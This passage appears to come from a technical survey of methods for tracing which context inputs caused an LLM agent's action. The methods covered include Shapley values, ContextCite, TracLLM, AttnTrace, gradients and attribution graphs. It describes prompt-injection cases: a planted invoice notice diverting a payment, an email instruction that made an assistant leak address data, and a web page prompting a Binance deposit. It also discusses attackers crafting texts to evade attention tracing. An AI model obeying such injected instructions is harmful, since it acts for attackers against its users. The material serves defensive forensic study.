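The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among its members. To apply it to an agent, imagine adding the inputs to an empty context one at a time and crediting each with the change in probability it brings. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. For $n$ inputs,

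$$\phi(i) = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is the set of inputs already in the context when $i$ is added, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $R$ come before $i$. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the total effect of the context.

In the original payment case, whichever of the email and the notice is added second completes the pair and gets full credit. Each is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The other six inputs never change the outcome, so their Shapley values are 0.

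In the copy variant, only the relative order of the email and the two notices matters. The email gets the credit when at least one notice comes before it, which happens in 2/3 of the orders. A notice gets the credit only when it comes after the email and before the other notice, which happens in 1/6 of the orders. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the email and 1/6 for each notice, so both notices now have nonzero scores. But their scores shrink as the number of copies grows. With five copies, the email gets 5/6 and each notice only 1/30.

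An exact calculation needs the probability of the action for every subset, which takes 256 passes for the payment agent and is infeasible for 200 texts. Investigators therefore sample random orders and average the credits. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses 50 orders for questions with about ten inputs. For the payment agent, 50 orders would take about 350 passes if the program didn't reuse earlier results, which is more than the 256 needed to test every subset. With 200 texts, 20 orders take about 4,000 passes.

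A small sample of orders can miss a redundant cause. In the copy variant, a given notice has a 40% chance of receiving no credit with five random orders and a 3% chance with 20.

*MaxShapley* avoids repeated removals by having a language model break the answer into key points and judge how well each source supports each point. A program then calculates Shapley values from these judgements without running the original model again. This takes less computation, but it measures what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call *corroborative* attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, rather than *contributive* attribution, which identifies the sources that made the model produce it. A judge would find that the notice supports the account number, but might give the email no credit because it contains no number.

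### ContextCite: regression over random subsets

ContextCite tests random subsets of the inputs and fits a simple formula that predicts the probability of the action from the inputs present. The method has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for each input to decide whether it goes into the context, and repeat this to obtain a few dozen random subsets.
2. Calculate the probability of the original answer for each subset.
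3. Convert each probability $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, known as its *logit*. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a logit can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results and use its weights as scores.

Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if subset $j$ includes input $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_j$ be the logit for that subset. The method chooses the weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

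$$\sum_j \Bigl(y_j - b - \sum_i w_i x_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The first part measures how badly the formula predicts the results. The second part, the *LASSO* penalty, pushes small weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more of them. The method can then work with fewer tests than inputs, as long as only a few inputs matter. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 subsets to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both had close to the sum of their separate effects, so the linear formula fitted well.

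It fits less well when inputs work only together. For simplicity, this example uses plain probabilities and no penalty. With many random subsets, each input's weight approaches its average effect, which is also the basis of the random-inclusion scores described earlier. In the original payment case, the email and the notice each get a weight of 1/2. The fitted formula then predicts a 25% chance of a wrong transfer with the email alone, where the true chance is zero, and 75% with both, where it is 100%. The ranking is right, but the formula doesn't show that the agent makes the wrong transfer only when it has both documents. Large prediction errors may mean that inputs are interacting.

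The table compares the four scores, again using plain probabilities and no penalty.

| Case and input | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: email, notice | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Noisy: email, notice | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Copy: email | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Copy: each notice | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Any case: each other input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five copies of the notice, each copy has a regression weight of only 0.03, and the LASSO penalty could easily set all five to zero.

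ContextCite also tests contexts that differ greatly from the one in the incident, because each subset omits about half the inputs. A payment agent without the invoice, the purchase order and the policy may stop for reasons unrelated to the fraud. Leave-one-out changes the context much less, so its scores reflect the incident more closely.

### TracLLM's group search

Shapley values account for both joint and redundant causes but require too much computation for long contexts. TracLLM, the method of Wang and colleagues, computes them for groups of texts rather than individual texts, and splits only the groups that matter. The investigator chooses $K$, the number of texts it returns.

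1. Divide the context in half, then divide the halves, and so on until there are more than $K$ groups.
2. Treat each group as a single input and calculate its score.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2. Stop when every remaining group contains only one text.

On the payment agent with $K = 2$, the search begins with four groups: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}. The groups containing the email and the notice each have a Shapley value of 1/2, and the other two have 0. The search keeps {3, 4} and {5, 6} and splits them into single inputs. Inputs 3 and 6 now score 1/2 each, so the search returns them. With exact Shapley values, this takes 28 distinct contexts instead of 256.

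Like delta debugging, TracLLM's search discards large parts of the context and divides the rest. But delta debugging keeps as many inputs as it needs to reproduce the failure, while TracLLM ranks the groups and always returns $K$ texts. With $K = 5$, it would return the email, the notice and three documents that did not contribute to the failure. With $K = 2$ in the copy variant, it would return the email and only one of the notices.

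Wang and colleagues calculate that the number of queries TracLLM needs grows in proportion to $K \cdot e \cdot \log n$, where $e$ is the number of random orders and $n$ the number of texts. For plain Shapley values, it grows in proportion to $e \cdot n$. With 200 texts, $K = 5$ and 20 orders, TracLLM needs about 1,160 queries, while plain Shapley values need 4,000. TracLLM's queries also get shorter as the search discards groups, so the model processes only about a ninth as much text.

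TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of an input's credits, because an input in a joint cause gets no credit in the orders where its partner comes later, and these zeros pull its average down. With 20 orders in the copy variant, the ordinary averages are about 0.67 for the email and 0.17 for each notice. Averaging the four largest credits raises them to about 1 and 0.74, which makes the notices much easier to see.

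This makes weak causes harder to distinguish from noise when the probabilities fluctuate. If adding an irrelevant document randomly shifts the probability up or down by about 0.05, the ordinary average of its credits will be close to zero, but its four largest credits will average about 0.07.

By default, TracLLM runs the search separately with single-input scoring, leave-one-out and Shapley values, and gives each text the highest of its three scores. It doubles the leave-one-out scores first, because they tend to be smaller.

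### What TracLLM's guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values always returns every responsible text, under four assumptions:

- The value $v(S)$ is 1 if the model produces the original output and 0 if it doesn't, with nothing in between.
- The Shapley values are exact.
- $K$ is at least the number of responsible texts.
- Either the output needs all of the responsible texts, or any one of them is enough.

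A group with no responsible text never changes the output, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with a responsible text always has a positive value, because adding it last changes the output if all the responsible texts are needed, and adding it first changes the output if any one is enough. At most $K$ groups contain a responsible text, so all of them survive each round.

The original payment case meets the last assumption, but the copy variant doesn't, because the agent needs the email and either notice. With $K = 3$ and the inputs in their usual order, the search still finds the email and both notices. But if the email were next to the first notice, in the same group, that group would be enough to cause the wrong transfer, and no other group would. The group with the second notice would score zero, and the search might discard it.

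Wang and colleagues conclude from the proof that an attacker will struggle to plant texts that are both effective and hard to trace. But the proof doesn't cover an attacker who plants one email and several copies of a notice. Its other assumptions don't hold in ordinary use either, because the program samples the orders and the investigator doesn't know how many texts are responsible.

If more than $K$ texts may be responsible, Wang and colleagues remove the $K$ texts found and run TracLLM again, repeating this until the output changes. In the copy variant with $K = 2$, this would stop too early, because removing the email and one notice prevents the wrong transfer, and the second notice would stay in the files.

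### Finding the step, then the sentence

ContextCite and TracLLM treat the context as a collection of texts in no particular order of time, but an agent builds its context step by step. Qian and colleagues use this order to decide where to look first. Their method reveals the recorded run to the model one component at a time, where a component is a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or one of the agent's own thoughts or actions. After each component $C_i$, it calculates the log-probability of the final action $a$ and records the gain:

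$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1,\ldots,C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1,\ldots,C_{i-1}).$$

The method then examines the sentences in the components with the largest gains. Each sentence's score is the sum of two values, both calculated without any later components. *Drop* is how much removing the sentence lowers the log-probability. *Hold* is the log-probability with the sentence alone minus the log-probability with the whole context up to that component.

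In one case, a user asked an assistant to read an email about a project. The email contained an injected instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the assistant obeyed. The tool result containing the email had the largest gain, and the injected instruction was the highest-scoring sentence in that result.

In another case, which involved no attacker, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. Qian and colleagues tested the method on only eight constructed runs, and counted as correct the sentences that five people agreed had most likely led to the action. The results therefore show agreement with human readers but don't prove that those sentences caused the action.

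The gain is also the credit an input would receive in a single Shapley order, the order in which the agent read the documents. It therefore tends to favour whichever part of a joint cause the agent read last. The payment agent reads the email before the notice, so the probability of the wrong transfer stays near zero after the email and jumps after the notice. The method would examine the notice and could skip the email. Reversing the reading order would swap the two. In the copy variant, only the first of the two notices gets the gain.

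An investigator can reduce this risk by also running leave-one-out on whole inputs. This takes nine passes for the payment agent and finds the email in every version of the case, but the two methods together still miss the second notice in the copy variant.

### When the model already knows the content

A model may also have learned an input's content during training. It can then produce the same output without that input, so the input gets a low score. This knowledge is a redundant cause that deleting inputs can't remove.

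In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this by training three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions with six passages in the context, three from those documents and three from a collection not used in this training. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally fell after the training, and the rankings changed too. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

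Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages a model already knew, but the results were close to chance. They regard a low score for a passage that supports the answer as an error, but the score is correct for an investigator who wants to know whether removing the passage would have prevented the output. A low score doesn't show that the passage was accurate or irrelevant.

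Wang and colleagues suggest calculating the probability of the output with no context. If that probability is high, the output probably also depends on what the model learned in training. For the payment agent it would be close to zero, since the model could only have got the fraudster's account number from the documents. The check matters more for an error such as an outdated price, which may have been in the training data as well as on the retrieved page.

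## Reading the model's internals: attention and gradients

The methods so far change the context and observe the effect on the action. Attention weights and gradients come from inside the model instead, and anyone who runs the model can obtain them. Either can score every document, however many there are, with one forward pass over the recorded text, plus a backward pass for gradients. But neither removes anything from the context, so a high score is only a prediction of what removal would do.

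### From attention weights to a document score

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. A head calculates a query vector $q$ for the current token and a key vector $h_j$ for each earlier token $j$. The better the two match, the larger the weight:

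$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_i}}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{q \cdot h_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. One head's weights add up to 1, so the earlier tokens compete for them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 sets of weights for every token it writes.

The simplest way to score a document is to average all these weights. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, define the attention from an output $Y$ back to a context token $i$ as

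$$\text{Attn}(i, Y) = \frac{1}{L \cdot H \cdot |Y|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{|Y|} \alpha^{l,h}_{i,j},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each and $|Y|$ the number of output tokens. The document's score is the average of this value over its tokens. For the payment agent, $Y$ would be the account number in the tool call.

Averaging the token weights in a long document hides a short planted sentence. Summing them favours long documents, because a thousand tokens with tiny weights can outscore one important line.

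Attention weights also leave out part of the mechanism. A head multiplies each weight by a further vector, the token's *value*, and passes on the result, so a token with a large weight has little effect if its value is close to zero. Information can also reach the model's output indirectly. The payment agent reads the email before the notice, so the vectors for the notice's tokens may already contain information from the email. When the model writes the account number, it can get that information from the notice alone, and the email may get a low score even though the wrong transfer depends on it.

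### From gradients to a document score

A gradient is a list of rates of change. The model first converts each token into a vector called an *embedding*. A *backward pass* then works back from the output through the layers and calculates how fast the action's log-probability would change if each number in each embedding changed slightly. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use this score for a source $s$ as a baseline:

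$$G(s) = \sum_{i \in s} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log p(Y \mid X)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1 .$$

Here $X$ is everything the model reads, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and the bars mean adding up the absolute values of the rates. Because absolute values discard the sign, the company's payment policy could get a high score even if it makes the wrong transfer less likely by requiring staff to confirm new bank details by telephone. A variant called *gradient × input* multiplies each rate by the corresponding embedding value and keeps the sign.

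A more serious problem is that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while an investigator wants to know the effect of removing a whole document. Suppose $x$ is the notice's strength, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the probability of the wrong transfer is $1/(1+e^{10-20x})$. Removing the notice lowers this probability from almost 100% to almost 0. But the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.0009, so someone relying on the gradient would conclude that the notice hardly matters.

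*Integrated gradients* address this by measuring the slope at many points between an uninformative baseline and the real input. As *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) explains, the baseline is typically the embedding of a padding token, which models use to fill empty space. For one number $x_i$ in the input, with baseline $x'_i$,

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, dt,$$

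where $F$ is the output under study. In the example with the dial, this gives 0.9999, the full effect of removing the notice.

The two methods also treat redundant causes differently. Suppose each input $i$ of the payment agent has an adjustable strength $x_i$, and the probability of the wrong transfer is $x_3 x_6$ in the original case and $x_3(x_6 + x_7 - x_6 x_7)$ in the copy variant.

| Case and input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
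|---|---|---|
| Original: email, notice | 1 | 1/2 |
| Copy: email | 1 | 2/3 |
| Copy: each notice | 0 | 1/6 |

In this idealised agent, the gradient matches leave-one-out and misses both notices, while integrated gradients match the Shapley values. A real model responds less neatly, partly because an embedding halfway between a padding token and a word does not correspond to any text.

Integrated gradients are also slow, because each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that explaining a single 5,000-token output can take more than 10 hours.

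Some newer methods change what the gradient measures. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures a token's influence on the model's whole distribution over next tokens, or on how uncertain the model is. In token-removal tests with six models and two sets of texts, these scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and text set.

### Why average attention is noisy

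*AttnTrace* gives two reasons why average attention can miss the responsible text. The first is that the attention weights within a text concentrate on a few tokens, often full stops, known as *attention sinks*. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses these tokens to gather information about the sentence. The weights on the other tokens carry little information, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the score.

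The second reason is *dispersion*. When several texts push the model towards the same output, they share the attention, so each gets less. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the largest weight that one head can give to any of $m$ important tokens. If the tokens have identical key vectors, none can receive more than $1/m$ of the attention. The limit becomes looser as the key vectors become less alike. In the copy variant, the two notices contain the same account number, so each copy of a digit might get at most about half the weight, or about a fifth if there were five copies.

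The proof covers a single head and the first output token, so Wang and colleagues also looked for dispersion in a working model. They planted ten PoisonedRAG texts for one question and found that the key vectors of the texts' final tokens formed a cluster. As they added planted texts across many questions, the highest attention weight on any planted token fell, even though they removed ordinary texts to keep the context the same length.

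### AttnTrace's two remedies

AttnTrace first averages only the $K$ tokens with the most attention in each text. If $R_t$ is this set of tokens in text $C_t$, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the context, the score is

$$e(\mathcal{C}, C_t) = \frac{1}{\min(K, |C_t|)} \sum_{i \in R_t} \text{Attn}(i, Y).$$

The default is $K = 5$. Suppose five of a planted text's 130 tokens have an attention of 0.01 and the rest have 0.0001. The text's plain average is about 0.0005, not much higher than the average for a harmless text whose tokens all have 0.0003. Averaging only the top five tokens gives 0.01 for the planted text and still 0.0003 for the harmless one.

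To counter dispersion, AttnTrace repeats the calculation on $B$ random subsets of the context, each containing a share $\rho$ of the texts:

$$\text{score}(C_t) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\bigl[C_t \in \mathcal{C}^{(b)}\bigr] \; e\bigl(\mathcal{C}^{(b)}, C_t\bigr).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if subset $b$ includes the text and 0 otherwise. By default, $B = 30$ and $\rho = 0.4$, so each subset contains three of the payment agent's eight inputs. In the copy variant, 71% of the subsets that contain one notice leave out the other, so the model's attention isn't split between the two. Both notices should therefore get high scores, which they don't with leave-one-out.

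The formula divides by $B$ rather than by the number of subsets that included the text, so a text's score depends partly on how many subsets happened to include it. In a long context, a text appears in 12 of the 30 subsets on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 3, so the scores of two equally influential texts can easily differ by a quarter. Dividing each total by the text's own count would remove this source of noise.

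AttnTrace's subsets are similar to ContextCite's, but AttnTrace doesn't check whether the model would still choose the action. It feeds in the recorded output every time and measures the attention. Given a subset with the notice but no email, the real agent would pay the correct account, but AttnTrace still feeds in the fraudster's number, and the notice still gets a high score. The email can get a high score only if the model attends to it directly while processing the number.

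Wang and colleagues tested a similar pair of texts. One contained a true fact from Wikipedia and a false one from an entertainment magazine, and the other contained an instruction to answer from the magazine. AttnTrace found 99% of these texts among the five it returned for each question. But both texts repeated the user's question word for word, which probably increased the model's attention to them. An email that only mentions a notice might be harder to find.

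### Learning which attention heads matter

Attention heads serve different functions, so averaging their weights mixes useful signals with irrelevant ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry show this with a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. As the model wrote its answer, one head in layer 19 gave large weights to the three field goal distances in the text, while heads in layers 6 and 25 gave large weights to apparently unrelated words.

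Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. A source's score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{lh}\, \text{Attn}_{lh}(s),$$

where $\text{Attn}_{lh}(s)$ is the attention from the output to the source in one head, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, AT2 hides random halves of the context in 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and measures how the probability of the original output changes. It then adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict these changes as well as possible. The training requires about 64,000 forward passes for each model. After that, scoring a new output takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

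Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 predicted the effects of removing parts of the input about as well as ContextCite, which needs many removals for each new case. It did so even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention worked badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

That result may not extend to attacks. In AttnTrace's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 beat average attention at finding injected instructions but did worse at finding planted falsehoods. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads differ between tasks and that AT2 still suffers from dispersion. An investigator could train AT2 on the agent's own past runs, ideally including simulated attacks.

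### Does attention explain behaviour?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. That year, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. They could also often change the weights substantially without changing the output much. Serrano and Smith found that an attention weight helps predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predict it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

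Whether attention weights explain a model's behavior depends on what the explanation is for. An investigator needs to know what would have happened without a document, and researchers can test whether attention predicts this by removing documents. In ContextCite's tests, average attention predicted the effects of removal well for some models and very badly for others. AT2 later made good predictions from the same kind of weights by learning which attention heads to use. Attention weights therefore contain information about causes, but a plain average doesn't extract it reliably.

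The newer tests also reverse Serrano and Smith's ranking. AT2 consistently beat the gradient baseline, and in AttnTrace's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, even average attention found far more of the planted texts than gradients did. A likely reason is that a gradient can approximate the effect of a small change inside the model, such as setting one attention weight to zero, but removing a document is a much larger change.

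Jain and Wallace found that attention is easy to manipulate, but they did so by changing the weights inside the model, and an attacker can usually change only the text. Wang and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for malicious texts that would produce the attacker's answer while attracting little attention. It was hard to lower these texts' attention scores below 0.3 without losing the answer, while ordinary texts typically scored below 0.1. AttnTrace traced every successful attack in this experiment, which covered 50 questions. A text with a subtler aim than dictating an answer might be easier to disguise.

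Removing the highest-scoring texts and running the model again tests whether those texts caused the misbehavior, which attention scores alone do not show. Wang and colleagues did this with an agent for health records whose memory contained three malicious entries. Deleting the five highest-scoring texts cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 3%.

### Tracing one wrong token

*Relevance propagation* starts with a score at the output and divides it among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. It uses special rules for each type of calculation, which make the result less noisy than an ordinary gradient, and still takes one backward pass.

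Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use a version called AttnLRP to explain why a model preferred a wrong token to a better one. They trace the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens, so anything that supports both equally cancels out. For the payment agent, an investigator could compare the scores at the first digit where the fraudster's account number differs from the supplier's. A document that made the agent more likely to pay at all, such as the invoice, would then get little credit.

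Tan and colleagues collected failures from four benchmarks and kept only those where replacing a single token would have put the model back on course. One benchmark, GAIA2, tests agents on tasks involving messages, calendars and files, and its inputs averaged 12,374 tokens. Only 17% of the 300 GAIA2 failures qualified, mostly because no such replacement could be found, so many agent errors have no single wrong token to trace.

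For most of the qualifying failures on GAIA2 and on the coding and instruction-following tests, the scores of the input tokens were enough to suggest an explanation. In one case, a small model used a comma after a user had forbidden commas, and the scores showed that the word "commas" had too little influence. Many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained. Reading the scores also takes judgement. On the coding cases, two readers initially agreed only 47% of the time about whether the scores explained the failure, and their agreement rose to 88% after they discussed the criteria.

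To test whether the highest-scoring tokens contributed to the error, Tan and colleagues masked them in 60 failures until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. This shows that the masked tokens supported the error, although the model's new choice was not necessarily correct.

### Long chains of reasoning

Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act. As with replay, this text can hide the original source, because attention and gradients mostly point to the reasoning the agent copied the account number from. Pan and colleagues measured this effect with AttnLRP on a task that required finding several facts in a long text. As the model's reasoning grew longer, its share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant input tokens among the top-scoring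 tenth fell from 26% to below 10%.

Their method, FlashTrace, traces the output in several rounds. The first round divides the credit for the action between the inputs and the reasoning. The next round explains the reasoning tokens, giving more weight to those that received more credit. If $w^{(k)}$ is the credit that the inputs receive in round $k$, and $r_k$ is the share that goes to the reasoning, the final score is

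$$w = w^{(0)} + r_0\, w^{(1)} + r_0 r_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

Suppose that in the first round the notice receives 0.08, the email 0.01 and the reasoning 0.90. In the second round, the notice receives 0.25 and the email 0.15. After two rounds, the notice has 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.305 and the email has 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.145. The email scored low in the first round because its influence on the payment went through the reasoning.

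FlashTrace also treats a long output as one unit instead of tracing each token separately. It explained 5,000 tokens in under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues note that its scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the output, which is not directly a causal effect. So they checked the scores by masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring how far the output's probability fell.

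Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, begin with a removal. They run the recorded response through the model twice, once with the real context and once with the context tokens masked, and measure the difference in its log-probability. A backward pass then divides this difference among the tokens. At each step, the method replaces the slope at a single point with the slope of the straight line between the two runs:

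$$\text{gradient: } f'(a_1) \qquad\qquad \text{DeltaTrace: } \frac{f(a_1) - f(a_0)}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

Here $a_1$ is a value inside the model in the real run, and $a_0$ is the same value in the masked run. In the earlier example with the dial, DeltaTrace's slope is 0.9999 and the gradient's is 0.0009. When two multiplied quantities both change, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. The token scores therefore add up exactly to the measured difference. A negative score means the token made the response less likely.

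The total is a measured effect, but how it is split among the inputs depends on the method's rule. For the idealised copy variant, DeltaTrace would give the email 1/2 and each notice 1/4, while integrated gradients give the email 2/3 and each notice 1/6. Neither split is wrong, because the total effect of a joint cause can be split in more than one way.

On six tasks that involved finding facts in long texts, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace, in about the same time. When a question asked for eight facts at once, DeltaTrace recovered only 14% of the relevant text and FlashTrace 8%, so an incident with many contributing documents may be hard for both. Similar work on other models includes *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which adds up the direct and indirect paths from source to output in models that read both images and text.

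### An attribution graph of a prompt injection

An *attribution graph* shows some of the steps between a model's inputs and its output. To build one, researchers first train a replacement for parts of the model. The replacement expresses the model's calculations in terms of *features*, patterns that sometimes correspond to a recognisable concept, such as computer code or an apology. The graph shows which features were active at each token and how strongly each influenced the others. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the output changes. Tan and colleagues note that these graphs take a lot of computation and expertise, usually work only on short prompts, and need a separately trained replacement for each model.

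Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* applies the technique to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model. In the first case, the model searched a user's notes with a tool, and the result contained an injected instruction. The model then made one of the tool calls the attacker wanted but failed to send an email. The whole prompt had only 486 tokens.

The graph led back from the harmful tool call to the earlier, legitimate one. This suggested that the model was partly repeating a pattern rather than only obeying the attacker. But repetition could not be the whole explanation, because all 544 prompts in the test set had the same structure and most of the attacks failed.

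The researchers also altered features related to the word "email" in the injection. Strengthening them lowered the probability of a tool call from 76% to 38%, and reversing them lowered it to 46%. If these features had specifically encouraged the call, changes in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. The alterations may instead have disrupted the model, and larger ones made its replies unintelligible.

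A second experiment gave a clearer result. A web page about scones contained an instruction to deposit $2,000 with Binance, and the model complied when the browser tool returned only a text snippet. It stopped complying when the researchers added a separate "title" field to the tool's output, but not when they added a web address instead. The graph showed that the title had activated a feature that makes the model begin its reply with "I", as it often does when refusing. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model made the harmful call again.

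They had found a cause near the output and a cause in the input, but they couldn't trace the path between them because most of the influence on the "I" feature came from *error nodes*, the parts of the model's calculation that the replacement fails to reproduce. The edited inputs alone were enough to show which part of the tool's output mattered. The graph added a partial account of how the model's response changed, for one prompt and one small model.

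### When the model is closed

Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't reveal attention weights or gradients, so an investigator whose agent runs on such a model can't calculate any of the scores in this section for that model. AttnTrace instead uses the attention weights of a proxy model, Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues traced outputs from GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3.5 and other models this way, with results close to those for Llama's own outputs.

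That success is easier to explain for some causes than for others. Almost any model that processes the fraudster's account number will attend to the number's earlier appearance, so a proxy can show where the number came from. It is less reliable for showing why the agent trusted the notice because, as with leave-one-out, the scores reflect the proxy's behaviour rather than the agent's.

An open model also needs enough memory for the agent's history. For a 30,000-token context, average attention on Llama-3.1-8B used 74.8 GB of graphics memory. AttnTrace used 39.9 GB because it processes only part of the context at a time.

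## Accuracy and cost compared, and how to choose a method

The main direct comparisons cover methods that score inputs by removing them or by reading the model's internals. They leave out delta debugging and suspiciousness scores, so we can compare those two with the other methods only by how many replays each needs.

### Ten methods on planted texts

Wang and colleagues' TracLLM paper compares seven methods on contexts with planted texts. Their AttnTrace paper keeps the same design and adds average attention, AT2 and AttnTrace itself.

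Half of the test concerns prompt injection and uses 100 documents from each of three collections: MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that need several facts), NarrativeQA (long stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts). The researchers inserted an instruction at five random places in each document, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. They then cut each document into 100-word passages, about 112 for an average MuSiQue document.

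The other half uses PoisonedRAG, with five planted texts per question and 50 texts retrieved from the database. In both halves, Llama-3.1-8B read the context and each method returned the five texts it ranked highest. The table gives the *precision* (the share of those five texts that were planted) and the average number of seconds per case.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
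|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 (9) | 0.05 (11) | 0.08 (7) | 0.11 (2) | 0.33 (2) | 0.13 (1) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 (192) | 0.21 (464) | 0.19 (182) | 0.24 (33) | 0.27 (27) | 0.34 (19) |
| Self-citation | 0.22 (2) | 0.25 (3) | 0.21 (3) | 0.74 (1) | 0.68 (1) | 0.61 (1) |
| Shapley | 0.68 (456) | 0.71 (1,043) | 0.79 (418) | 0.82 (152) | 0.75 (146) | 0.71 (108) |
| ContextCite | 0.72 (411) | 0.78 (648) | 0.90 (362) | 0.83 (180) | 0.74 (170) | 0.74 (102) |
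| Average attention | 0.77 (2) | 0.72 (3) | 0.81 (2) | 0.87 (1) | 0.75 (1) | 0.84 (1) |
| AT2 | 0.87 (3) | 0.86 (4) | 0.95 (3) | 0.66 (2) | 0.66 (2) | 0.60 (1) |
| Single-input scoring | 0.94 (4) | 0.95 (5) | 0.98 (4) | 0.87 (2) | 0.77 (2) | 0.74 (2) |
| TracLLM | 0.94 (404) | 0.96 (645) | 0.98 (359) | 0.89 (144) | 0.80 (135) | 0.78 (96) |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 (22) | 0.96 (44) | 0.99 (19) | 0.96 (9) | 0.95 (8) | 0.89 (6) |

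The first three columns show the injection tests, and the last three show the tests with planted falsehoods. AttnTrace had the highest precision on five of the six sets and tied with TracLLM on NarrativeQA. On HotpotQA it scored 0.95 in 8 seconds, compared with 0.80 in 135 seconds for TracLLM. Gradients did little better than chance on several sets. Picking passages at random would give a precision of about 0.05 on MuSiQue and 0.10 on NQ.

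*Recall*, the share of planted passages that a method finds, is nearly the same as precision for the planted falsehoods. It is lower for the injections because an inserted instruction can be split across two passages. There are then about six planted passages, but a method can pick only five, so even a perfect method would find only about 82% of them. AttnTrace found 81% on MuSiQue.

### Why repeated texts favour some methods

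This test plants five texts, each enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. Single-input scoring works well here, but leave-one-out fails because the other four texts still produce the wrong answer when one is removed. In the original payment case, where two inputs cause the failure together, leave-one-out would work well and single-input scoring would fail.

Repetition also explains the weak results for Shapley values. If any one of five copies is enough, the first copy in each random order gets all the credit. The researchers used only five orders per injection case to keep the running time close to TracLLM's. Five orders would credit an average of 3.4 of the five copies, or 67%, which is close to the measured precision of 0.68 on MuSiQue. With 20 orders, precision rose to 0.95, but each case took 1,876 seconds.

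ContextCite has a similar problem. It includes each text half the time, so only one subset in 32 leaves out all five copies and shows what happens without the attack. The researchers raised the number of subsets from the usual 64 to 500, which still gives only about 16 without any of the copies.

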